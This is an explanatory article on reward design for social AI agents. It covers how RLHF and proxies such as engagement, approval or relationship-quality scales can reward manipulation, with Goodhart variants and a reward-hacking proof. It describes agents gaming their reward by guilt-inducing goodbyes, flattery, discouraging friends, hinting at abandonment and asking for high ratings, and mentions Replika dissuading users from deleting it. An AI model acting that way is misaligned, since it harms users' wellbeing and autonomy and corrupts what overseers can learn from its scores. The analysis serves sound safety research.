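# Reward Design for Social Agents: How Training on Relationship Quality Can Reward Manipulation

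## Social agents, reward training and proxies

A social agent is an AI system whose task is to interact with people, or with simulated people, over many turns or sessions. Examples include companion apps, tutors that follow a pupil through a school year, counselling chatbots and general assistants that remember earlier conversations. Developers train some of these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program produces behaviour, receives a numerical score and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. The score might be the time a person spends with the agent, the person's approval of a reply, a rating of the relationship or the completion of a social goal. The designer usually wants a relationship that is good for the person, which is harder to measure. An agent can often raise its score by manipulating the person instead, and reward design for social agents is largely a search for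 scores that do not reward manipulation.

### From interaction to relationship

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for people to respond socially to a technology, drawn from older research on human-computer interaction. The system must give social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and the user must perceive it as a source of communication and not only a channel. People in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their mobile phones, but a phone fails the second condition because it carries messages between humans. The system does not need to be intelligent. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist with simple preprogrammed rules. Its creator's secretary knew it was only a program, but still asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

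According to Kirk and colleagues, a series of interactions starts to feel like a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, when a substitute would not be good enough, and when past exchanges shape later ones. Memory allows an agent to build on past exchanges, and an agent that has adapted to one person is hard to replace with a generic one. Kirk and colleagues hold that the relationship's significance comes from the user's perception of it, so whether the system feels anything in return is largely irrelevant.

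Such use is now common, although the figures depend on what is counted. In November 2026 the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had looked up information with it. These figures are medians across countries and include anyone who has ever used AI in these ways, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*. Among daily AI users, 50% had used it as a companion, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). The survey included 15,925 interviews, but in 14 of the 16 countries Gallup used online samples without random selection, so the percentages are less reliable than the sample size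 suggests. Young people who used AI for company had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness after adjustment for other factors. The data cannot show whether loneliness leads to this use or results from it.

Adults show a similar pattern. A May 2026 survey described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Of these, 31% considered the chatbot a friend and 37% agreed that they would feel a personal loss without it. These are general assistants, and their makers say that companion-like use is rare, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). Both could be true if the companies count conversations and the survey counts people, since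 someone who mostly asks for recipes may still occasionally confide in the same system. Either way, choosing a reward for a general assistant partly means choosing what kind of relationships it forms with users.

### The training loop

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to say, and its reward is the number that training pushes it to increase. In early reinforcement learning, engineers often wrote the reward by hand, for instance giving a point for each second a simulated pole stayed upright. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply to a worried person, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's choices. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps.

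1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, which gives them a starting policy.
2. The model writes alternative replies to the same prompt, people mark the one they prefer, and developers fit a second model to predict those choices.
3. The policy writes new replies, the second model scores them, and training adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This step repeats many times.

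The second model is the reward model. Its usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability: with equal scores each reply has a 50% chance of being the preferred one, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%. The third step then has a compact mathematical form, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. In simplified notation, training looks for the policy that maximises

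J = average of R(s, a) − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

Here s is the prompt, a is the reply and R is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting policy, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from the starting policy's replies, and its scores become less reliable for replies unlike those.

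In this standard form, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply. The horizon, which is how far ahead rewards count towards a choice, is therefore a single message, so the reply's effect on the person a week later does not change the reward. Developers of a long-running agent can lengthen the horizon by basing the reward on a whole conversation, or on whether the user returns a month later.

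The score can come from an AI judge instead of people or a model of their preferences. An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt to score a conversation against written criteria, such as "did the agent show understanding?". A simulated user is a language model that plays the person during training, so the agent can hold thousands of conversations without human participants. One model can fill both roles. *Sotopia-RL* (2025), a method for training socially skilled language models, uses simulated conversation partners and a language model that labels the reward for each utterance. When its developers replaced the labelling model, GPT-4o, with weaker ones, the labels still correlated above 0.7. This suggests that the labels are consistent, but judges that agree can still make the same errors.

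Work on social agents commonly uses four kinds of reward. Engagement rewards measure how much people use the agent, for example in minutes, messages or return visits. Approval rewards come from the user's feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. Relationship rewards are based on ratings of qualities like trust or closeness, which may come from a person, a simulated partner or an AI judge. Goal-completion rewards depend on whether a conversation reaches a set result, such as an agreement in a negotiation.

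### Target and proxy

Suppose parents hire a tutor and, since they cannot sit in on the lessons, ask their child to rate each one out of five. At first the ratings are informative, because children tend to like tutors who explain things well. Then the parents tie the tutor's pay to the ratings. A tutor who quietly does the child's homework now gets fives, and the child learns less than before.

In this story, the parents want learning, which is the target. The rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity that they reward in its place. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving the target, or while damaging it. A standard example, which Kirk and colleagues repeat, is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to create more mess to clean up. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once someone optimises it.

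Lambert describes the reward signal in RLHF as "at best a proxy objective", and for social agents the gap between proxy and target is partly due to timing. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object that current training treats what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them later. Satisfaction and engagement data immediately reflect companionship and relief from loneliness, but not a reduced tolerance for friction with other people or a gradual withdrawal from them. Denton and colleagues draw on existing studies and do not single out reward training as the cause of the harms they list. They also describe benefits. For example, rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI system can make a person more confident when they later have it with another person. A preference rating taken on the day would look much the same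 whether the interaction went on to help or harm the user.

The cleaning robot games a sensor, but the social agent's score often depends on a person's judgement, which conversation can change.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation here means influencing someone by covert or exploitative means rather than by giving them good reasons. Philosophers still dispute the exact definition, even for manipulation between humans. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes four features that definitions draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

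An agent has an *incentive* for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows from the agent's actions to their effects and from those effects to the reward. If a path to the reward runs through the person's mood, beliefs or preferences, the agent can earn reward by changing them. The agent may still not act on the incentive, for example because it has had too little training to find the strategy.

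*Intent* separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how an action affects an objective, and they make no claim about inner experience. One possible test is to change how an action affects the person and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. There is no agreed way to measure intent, and proposed methods often need access to the model's internal representation of the world.

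*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Someone may know that an app earns money from subscriptions but not realise that training favoured its sad goodbyes because they kept users talking. Asking people whether they noticed is an unreliable check, since the question itself can prompt a yes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes covertness central to its definition of manipulation, in which the system covertly steers the user towards an objective that the user cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that fails in some cases.

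Judging *harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. On one account that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person who would have been better off, on balance, without it. But people change with or without an AI system, and deciding which changes are for the worse requires a value judgement. Some covert influence looks beneficial. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia.

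None of the four features requires a designer who wants users manipulated. Language models can learn manipulation by imitating human writing, which contains plenty of it, and reward training can also teach it. Suppose a companion agent produces two replies to a user who wants to log off, a plain goodnight and one that hints at hurt feelings, and the second keeps the user talking. If the reward is based on minutes of conversation, training makes that kind of reply more likely. The update depends only on the score, not on why the user stayed. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example from video recommendation, where a system that maximises engagement could steer viewers into a long series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it.

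A system can manipulate people further if it optimises over a longer horizon. It cannot get someone addicted in a single step, but over many steps it could move them there gradually. Shortening the horizon only partly solves this, because a company that keeps retraining and adjusting a short-horizon system according to its profits still applies some long-term pressure. The system also doesn't need to be given manipulative tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without explicit instructions on how to do it.

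### Persuasion and warmth

Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the person knows about the influence and agrees to it. In persuasion, the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it. In coercion, the person knows but does not agree. Deception is a special case of manipulation, which can also use true statements. For example, an accurate list of recent plane crashes can be used to keep someone off a flight. Some cases are unclear, such as personalised advertising, or graphic pictures of the effects of smoking that tell the viewer nothing new.

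Warmth is not in itself manipulation. Lambert compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the user to stop overthinking it. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests one practice run and some rest. Its sympathy is open and helps the user with what they came for. The same tone would deserve suspicion if training had favoured it because it kept users online longer, and readers may not be able to tell from the wording alone why training favoured it. Banning influence would not solve this, because a system that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises is useless unless it changes what the student believes, and the student can consent to that.

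### Social reward hacking and socioaffective alignment

Kirk and colleagues define social reward hacking as a system's use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn the system short-term reward while harming the user's long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings. They compare it to romance fraud, in which a scammer builds trust to exploit it. Their examples include flattery, excessive agreement and emotional appeals against ending the relationship. Chatbots from the companion company Replika, for instance, have dissuaded users from deleting the app. They think the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people at least know how to look for an adversary.

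The term covers cases that a narrower use of "reward hacking" leaves out. *Sotopia-RL* uses "reward hacking" for an improvement that holds only with one partner model, depends on one evaluator or fails to carry over to humans. A guilt-inducing farewell that works on every simulated user, scores well with every evaluator and also works on real people would not count as reward hacking under that definition.

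Kirk and colleagues call the wider aim socioaffective alignment, which means aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and emotional life influence each other. Conventional alignment research tends to assume that people's preferences are stable and exist before the interaction. In a long relationship, the agent can change both what a person wants and how that person judges the agent's behaviour, so the alignment target changes during training and use. The argument is conceptual and draws mostly on research from single sessions, so Kirk and colleagues call for studies of real relationships over time.

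They set out three dilemmas that arise within a single user, and link each to a basic psychological need. The first, linked to *competence*, is between the present and the future self. An agent that does whatever a person asks may make them feel competent while the underlying skill decays, whereas an agent that holds back help for the person's later benefit has to decide how much present discomfort that benefit justifies. The second concerns *autonomy*. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a trusted agent can help a person choose well but can also create preferences the person would not otherwise have formed. The third is between AI companionship and human company. An agent may ease loneliness and meet part of the need for *relatedness*, but a companion that never disagrees gives no practice in compromise. Loneliness and poor human relationships often come before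 strong attachment to an AI system, so the people most likely to rely on such an agent may be those with the fewest human relationships to turn to.

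## What relationship quality is and how it is measured

Relationship quality is a person's own judgement of whether their relationship is good or bad. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition and cites research that links unhappy marriages to poorer physical health, high blood pressure, weaker immune function, earlier death, lower productivity at work and lower well-being in children. If the same links held for a person's relationship with an AI system, relationship quality would look like an attractive reward. But the goal is a relationship that is good for the person, and the score measures how good it seems to them. How closely the score matches the goal depends on the instrument and on the relationship.

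### Self-report scales

Most research on couples relies on questionnaires. A widely used one is the Couples Satisfaction Index (CSI), which the psychologists Funk and Rogge published in 2007. They began with a large pool of questions from existing measures and separated those about satisfaction from those about communication. They then used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how precisely each question distinguishes people at different levels of satisfaction, and kept the most informative questions. Scores on the full 32-question version range from 0 to 161, and a score below 104.5 indicates dissatisfaction, according to *Supplement 2*, a catalogue of couple measures.

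Christensen (2009), in *Couple Questionnaire*, asks couples who are starting therapy to rate the happiness of their relationship, "all things considered", from 0 (extremely unhappy) to 6 (perfect). They also rate how true it is that they have a warm and comfortable relationship with their partner. Both answers cover the month before they decided to come to therapy. The 16-item form in NovoPsych's *Couples Satisfaction Index* (2025) adds scales between pairs of opposites, such as sturdy and fragile or enjoyable and miserable. These items are almost entirely about feelings, and someone could complete them without reporting anything either partner had done.

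Two people's totals are comparable only if both use the items in the same way. *A Rasch Analysis of the Couples Satisfaction Index* examined the four-item version among 186 people in intercultural relationships and found worrying differences in how the items worked across age groups, gender identities and countries. However, Wang, Lee and Ma, in *The Chinese Version of the Couples Satisfaction Index*, found no significant difference between genders on any item. For an agent with users in many countries, some of the variation in reward between users could come from the questionnaire rather than from how the agent treated them.

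The Perceived Relationship Quality Components inventory, which Fletcher, Simpson and Thomas published in 2000, divides relationship quality into satisfaction, commitment, intimacy, trust, passion and love. People answer questions such as "How much do you trust your partner?" on a seven-point scale. The underlying model treats the six components as partly independent expressions of one overall judgement. This looks useful for reward design because separate scores might show that an agent was increasing passion while trust stayed flat, but it only works if people can report on the components separately.

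### Sentiment override

There is good reason to doubt that people can accurately answer specific questions about their relationships. Sentiment override is the tendency to answer such questions from a general feeling about the relationship. For example, a person who doesn't know how many times their partner hugged them last week may guess that it was often because they are happy with the relationship.

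Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, analyzed two surveys of Americans in relationships. In the first, 2,000 people rated 206 statements from 29 scales meant to measure 27 constructs, such as trust, appreciation and commitment. In the second, 1,439 people rated statements from a pool of 408 covering 34 constructs. The researchers then fitted a bifactor model, which divides the variation shared among answers into one general factor behind all the items and smaller factors behind groups of items. The general factor accounted for 73% of the shared variation in the first survey and 82% in the second. The remaining variation formed loose groups of items about emotional attachment, negative evaluations and sex, which were too weak to count as separate measurements.

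In the first survey, the item "My partner understands me" had a loading of 0.89 on the general factor. Squaring a loading gives the share of an item's variation that the factor explains, so general feeling explained about 79% of the variation in answers to a question about understanding. An item about the partner pushing, slapping, hitting or kicking the respondent had a loading of only 0.15, so the factor explained about 2% of its variation. This may be partly because most people give the same answer to a question about violence, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything. Even so, a score that mainly captures general feeling would carry very little information about whether someone's partner hits them.

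Trust, affection and understanding may occur together in real relationships, so a strong general factor does not by itself prove that people answer carelessly or with bias. Kim and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a long run of similar questions could have encouraged similar answers. They also checked whether the factor was just a habit of rating everything favourably, using statements such as "I have good athletic ability". The factor's correlation with this habit was 0.34, so the habit explains only a small part of the pattern.

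A developer who averages ratings of trust, intimacy and appreciation is mostly measuring one thing, the user's general feeling about the agent. An agent that improves this feeling will probably get a higher trust rating too, whether or not it has become more trustworthy.

### Partner reports and forecasts

If one person's answers reflect a general feeling, their partner's answers might supply information that those answers lack. Joel and colleagues tested this on an unusually large scale by combining 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples followed for 14 months on average. Both partners had completed questionnaires at the start, which gave 2,413 measures in total. The team used random forests, a machine-learning method that builds thousands of decision trees from random subsets of people and questions, checks each tree on people whose data were not used to build it, and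 averages the results.

Joel and colleagues report accuracy as the percentage of variance explained, where 100% is perfect prediction and 0% is no better than guessing the average for everyone. A person's own answers about the relationship explained 45% of the variance in their satisfaction at the start of a study. Their partner's answers explained 15%, and both sets together explained 46%, so the partner's view added almost nothing. Personality, mood and other individual traits did not add anything either. They think that these factors matter, but that their effects already show up in how a person sees the relationship.

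Some of the 45% may be circular, since a person's general feeling affects both the predictors and the satisfaction score. Joel and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and left trust, intimacy, love and passion out of their main analysis, because these arguably measure relationship quality itself. In a stricter check, they dropped eight more constructs, including appreciation and conflict. The models then explained less, but the partner's answers still added little.

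A partner report is even less useful when the partner is a social agent. The agent can describe how the relationship is going, but training shapes that description along with everything else the agent writes, so it is not a second, independent source of evidence.

Predictions became much weaker over time. Answers from the start of the studies explained at most 18% of the variance in satisfaction at the end, and no combination of answers explained more than 5% of the variance in how much relationships improved or got worse.

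A developer who cannot wait a year to find out whether a conversation helped might train a model to forecast the user's satisfaction a year later, and reward the agent with the forecast. With 18% of the variance in satisfaction explained, the typical error is only about 9% smaller than if the developer guessed the average for every user. With 5% of the variance in the change in satisfaction explained, the error is less than 3% smaller. The reward needs to capture change, because the agent should get credit for what it contributed, not for having a user who was already happy.

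The most reliable predictors in the study were beliefs about the partner's commitment, appreciation, sexual satisfaction, beliefs about the partner's satisfaction, and conflict. This creates a second difficulty, because a random forest can show that an answer helps prediction without showing that changing the answer would change the outcome. If a forecasting model gives weight to "My partner wants our relationship to last forever", an agent can raise the forecast by telling the user that it will never leave.

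Joel and colleagues used only questionnaires from the beginning of each study, but they suggest that change in relationship quality depends on outside events and on processes that develop over time. A social agent's developer would have an advantage over them, because a conversation log records some of these events and processes as they happen. Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*. They analysed the emotions of 101 couples during one positive and one negative interaction. Two years later, 17 couples had separated. Emotions in the positive interaction helped to predict which ones, while emotions in the negative interaction did not. The finding is tentative because so few couples separated, and Hilpert and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

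### Observers and therapists

Coded observation is another way to avoid self-report. Researchers record a couple talking, often about a disagreement, and trained coders use written definitions to mark behaviour such as criticism, affection or withdrawal. A second coder usually repeats part of the work to check agreement. This method is expensive and therefore uncommon. Kim and colleagues cite a review of 771 relationship studies in which 96% used self-report, and 99.4% of the 1,149 relationship variables that Joel and colleagues tested were self-ratings.

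Observation avoids relying on the respondent's general feeling about the relationship, but coders still have to decide what a behaviour means. A joke between partners can be affectionate or contemptuous, and an outsider may not know which. Kim and colleagues warn that coding schemes have validity problems of their own. Like a human coder, an AI judge that scores transcripts has to interpret behaviour from a record that leaves out the rest of the person's life.

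Psychotherapy researchers measure the working alliance, which is how well a therapist and client work together. In an influential 1979 account, the psychologist Edward Bordin defined it as agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them, and a bond between the two people. Clients, therapists and outside observers can rate it, and higher ratings are associated with somewhat better treatment results.

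The alliance is arguably a better model for a tutor or counselling agent than marital satisfaction, because two of its three parts refer to a purpose outside the relationship, and successful therapy normally ends. Marital satisfaction questionnaires have no equivalent, since a good marriage isn't expected to end. Rewarding only the bond would lose most of what makes the alliance useful. Even with all three parts included, clients can agree on poor goals, and bond ratings have the same weaknesses as any other report of closeness.

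### Commitment and the investment model

Satisfaction and commitment are different things, and a developer who wants users to stay may be more interested in commitment. The social psychologist Caryl Rusbult proposed the standard account, the investment model, in 1980. In simplified form:

commitment = satisfaction + investment − quality of alternatives

Satisfaction depends on what a person gets from the relationship compared with what they expect. Investment is what they have put into it and would lose by leaving, such as time, shared memories or mutual friends. Alternatives include other partners, friends, family and being alone. The model was meant to explain why some people stay in relationships that make them unhappy. Its explanation is that they have invested a lot or have nowhere better to go.

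The table applies the formula to an invented user of a companion agent, with each quantity on a scale from 0 to 10 and equal weights for simplicity.

| What the agent does | Satisfaction | Investment | Alternatives | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Gives more useful support | 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Builds a shared history that the user cannot take elsewhere | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
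| Discourages the user from seeing friends | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Helps the user repair a friendship | 6 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Three of these strategies each raise commitment by two points, but only the first makes the user happier with what they get. If commitment is the reward, training will favour whichever strategy the agent finds most easily, and it may be easier to sound doubtful about the user's friends than to give better advice. The last row is worse for the designer, because an agent that does something plainly good for the user loses half its reward.

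Some investment benefits the user. A tutor that knows which mistakes a pupil tends to make is more useful, so the pupil would lose something real by switching. The concern is with losses that exist mainly to make leaving painful. One way to separate the two is to ask what would happen if users could export their history to another service. They would still benefit from being known, but they would lose less by leaving.

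People already invest in AI systems in this way. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people recruited on Chinese online platforms who had emotional ties to a chatbot. Thirty-three described distress or other negative reactions when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory. One logged in from a new phone, found that the AI no longer remembered their conversations, and compared this to losing a close friend of many years. Some users also spent considerable time training an AI to suit them, and ten were willing to retrain it from scratch if it disappeared.

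Sentiment override also makes it hard to measure the three parts of the formula separately and reward only satisfaction. Kim and colleagues found that questionnaire items about investment and commitment reflect the same general factor as items about satisfaction. They stress that this finding is about questionnaires, and that investment and commitment may still be distinct in people's lives. However, the reward used in training is calculated from the questionnaire answers.

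### Satisfied people in harmful relationships

Rewarding satisfaction alone would also be inadequate, because people can be satisfied with a relationship that harms them. One reason is that people can come to expect less. Philosophers and economists call wants "adaptive preferences" when people have scaled them down to fit what is available. In the investment model, satisfaction is the difference between what someone gets and what they expect, so it rises when expectations fall, even if nothing else improves. Someone who has stopped expecting friends to call may be quite content with an agent that always answers.

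Coercive control is a more severe case, in which one partner isolates, monitors and regulates the other, with or without physical violence, until the other has little independent life left. Victims may give favourable answers because they are afraid of who will read them, or because they are cut off from people whose relationships they could compare with their own. The comparison with chatbots is limited because a chatbot cannot physically confine anyone, but isolation does not require force. An agent that takes up a person's evenings and gently agrees that their sister is selfish may partly isolate that person, and their satisfaction rating could stay high.

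A serious objection to this line of thought is that if outsiders can dismiss a satisfied report whenever they dislike the relationship, the person's own view stops counting. People in unusual relationships have often heard from others that they could not really be happy, and someone who finds a companion app helpful may reasonably resent the same treatment. It is probably better to keep the report and collect other evidence alongside it. Kim and colleagues recommend asking about specific events, how often they happen, and concrete circumstances, because the answers depend less on general feeling. For a companion agent, these questions might include how often the user saw friends this month, or whether they tried to cut down their use and failed. Sentiment override can also affect memory for events, so such questions reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

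### Do couple scales fit a person and a machine?

Some questionnaire items written for couples also work for chatbots. For example, a user can say whether their connection with a chatbot is enjoyable or miserable. Other items assume that the partner has a mind. To rate "Our relationship makes my partner very happy", a user first has to decide whether the chatbot can be happy, so the answer partly measures their beliefs about machine minds. Beliefs about a partner's commitment and satisfaction were among the best predictors of relationship quality in the study by Joel and colleagues, so some of the most informative items for couples are among the hardest to interpret for chatbots.

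Even items that make sense for an agent may mean something different than they do between people. Rare conflict between two people is usually a good sign, because both have their own interests and have found a way to accommodate them. Conflict will also be rare with an agent that has learned to agree with everything, but its rarity is then no evidence of how well the two sides get along.

Researchers have therefore begun to write scales specifically for human-AI relationships. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) defines companionship as a coordinated connection that people value for its own sake, that unfolds over time and that feels positive. Banks and a second scholar drafted statements based on this definition, and four experts reviewed them. Banks then gave 44 statements to 467 people in Britain and the United States who used AI for social purposes. Participants also pasted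 in two conversations to show that they had a companion. About three-quarters were thinking of a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and most of the rest used companion apps.

Twelve statements remained, in two groups. Seven concern an exchange that feels meaningful and improving, such as "My connection with [Name] makes me better". Five concern togetherness, such as "involves mutual care" and "is a strong bond". Banks then tested the grouping on 249 new people. Two of the three main measures of fit were good, but the third, RMSEA, was 0.098, above the commonly used limit of 0.08. Most other results were as expected. People with higher scores were more likely to agree that the AI provided companionship, and to choose a picture in which the circles for "self" and "AI" overlapped more. Unexpectedly, people who scored high on meaningful exchange were also *more* likely to use the AI for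 practical purposes, although the definition describes companionship as valued for its own sake.

Chen and colleagues developed the Human-AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) from their interviews. They turned interviewees' descriptions into statements and gave 49 of these to 673 Chinese users of conversational AI. For the main analysis, they randomly split the 474 who saw the AI as a confidant, friend, partner or family member into two halves, using one to find how the items grouped together and the other to test that grouping. The final scale has 20 items in four groups: emotional realism (the sense that the bond is real), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. This structure fit the data acceptably (RMSEA = 0.056). On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who saw it as a confidant 3.59, and those who saw it as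 a friend, partner or relative 4.17.

This is reasonable evidence that both instruments measure what their developers intended, but neither was intended to measure whether the relationship is good for the person. Banks separates companionship from its effects on well-being so that researchers can study how one influences the other. In the first sample, higher scores for meaningful exchange went with slightly less loneliness, but the scale explained under 2% of the variance, and the link was absent in the second sample. "Makes me better" is a user's belief about a benefit, and that belief may be wrong.

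Chen and colleagues also say that the HAABI measures the strength and content of a bond, not whether the bond is healthy. Total scores correlated at 0.54 with anxious attachment to the AI and at 0.53 with flourishing, so high scores were linked to something that sounds bad about as strongly as to something that sounds good. The flourishing result is weaker than it looks because the questions were about how interacting with the AI made people feel, which invites sentiment override, and everyone answered at a single point in time. The reporting is also inconsistent, since Chen and colleagues describe a five-point scale for flourishing but give an average of 5.83.

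The HAABI would be a particularly bad reward. One of its items is about feeling frightened when the AI seems ready to abandon the user, and agreement raises the score. Suppose an agent learned to frighten users by hinting that it might leave, and one user's answers to the five separation-anxiety items each rose by one point. The user's average over all 20 items would rise by 0.25, which is nearly half a standard deviation among emotionally attached users.

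The machine companionship scale has no item that rewards fear so directly, but it shares another weakness with the HAABI. In the final version of both scales, agreeing with any statement raises the score. Banks dropped reversed statements because they were not true opposites, and Chen and colleagues dropped them because they formed a separate cluster. These decisions are ordinary in scale development, but they mean that someone who tends to agree with everything gets a high score, and that no item lets users lower their score by reporting a specific harm.

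### What imperfect scales are still good for

Relationship scales are still useful. The general feeling behind people's answers is itself important, and it correlated at 0.61 with general well-being in the second survey by Kim and colleagues. Joel and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which people's views of their relationship strongly predicted divorce and break-up. Most people who call their relationship miserable have good reason to, and a therapist who sees a couple's score fall below the CSI cut-off has learned something worth following up. People who are satisfied in harmful relationships are a serious problem for anyone trying to help them, but there may be too few of them to erase the average link between satisfaction and health.

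The scales for human-AI bonds may acquire a comparable record, but they do not have one yet because their validation studies did not follow users over time. A researcher could already use the HAABI to find out which users would be most distressed if a model were withdrawn, since separation anxiety is the right thing to measure for that purpose.

The evidence for couple scales comes from people who answered questions for researchers or therapists, and whose partners had not spent months learning which behaviour would raise the score.

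## Why a good measure fails when an agent is trained on it

A relationship score that has been informative in research for decades can become misleading within one training run. The questionnaire is the same, but training searches through many possible behaviours for the ones that score highest, and those are not typical. This can happen even if the user's standards never change, so that they would give the same conversation the same rating on the first day and the hundredth. An agent that can change those standards has more ways to raise its score.

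### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the link between a goal and its proxy. These failures often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing large errors. Suppose a developer compares hundreds of conversation styles by how close users feel to the agent. Some styles score well because they suit people, and others because the users who tried them were having a good week. The top style has probably benefited from both. If quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, a style that scores four points above average is only two points better on average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is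 fairly mild under a bell curve, because a higher-scoring style is still better on average. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme differences in quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range where the proxy worked. Friends who talk more are usually closer, but an agent that maximises message counts might get a user to send 300 messages a day, where the pattern may no longer hold. The developer may have fitted a straight line to a pattern that levels off, or the pattern itself may change, for example if very heavy use mostly reflects compulsion. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as the system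 scales up.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. People tell secrets to those they trust, so disclosure is normally a sign of trust, but an agent can draw out secrets with probing questions without becoming more trusted. It can also raise its ratings without improving the relationship, most directly by asking users for five stars. If a good relationship raises ratings by putting users in a good mood, a joke just before the survey will raise them too.

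*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals responds to the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A companion agent that earns reward for every quarrel it resolves could likewise start quarrels to resolve. The adversary can also be a company. If an app store promotes companions with high closeness ratings, a developer can release whichever high-scoring version sells the most upgrades.

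These failures need different remedies. Collecting more ratings reduces noise, for example, but does nothing about an agent that asks for five stars.

### Hackable proxies

Developers could fix such problems one at a time, but they would still want to know whether any proxy is safe to optimise without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this question precise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

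J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

where J is the total reward that a policy earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. In other words, switching from A to B improves the proxy but makes the true outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never reduce the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable proxies are extremely rare. Across all policies, including those that choose randomly between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if both rank every policy in the same order. A constant proxy gives the agent nothing to learn, and a proxy with the same ranking as the true reward does not simplify it.

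A good measure fails under training because a policy can trade one behaviour for another in any proportion. Suppose a piece of useful advice is worth 3 compliments to a user, but the rating counts it as worth 2.9. An agent that replaces one piece of advice with 2.95 compliments raises its rating and leaves the user worse off. It can't give 2.95 compliments in one conversation, but it can average that many by adjusting the probability of each behaviour. Even a tiny difference between the relative values in the rating and those of the user therefore creates an opportunity for hacking.

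The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It also treats both reward functions as fixed, so it does not cover an agent that changes what the user values. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

If the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen. A developer who chooses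 between five fixed scripts for a counselling agent might therefore find a safe proxy, but one who trains the agent's wording freely cannot expect to.

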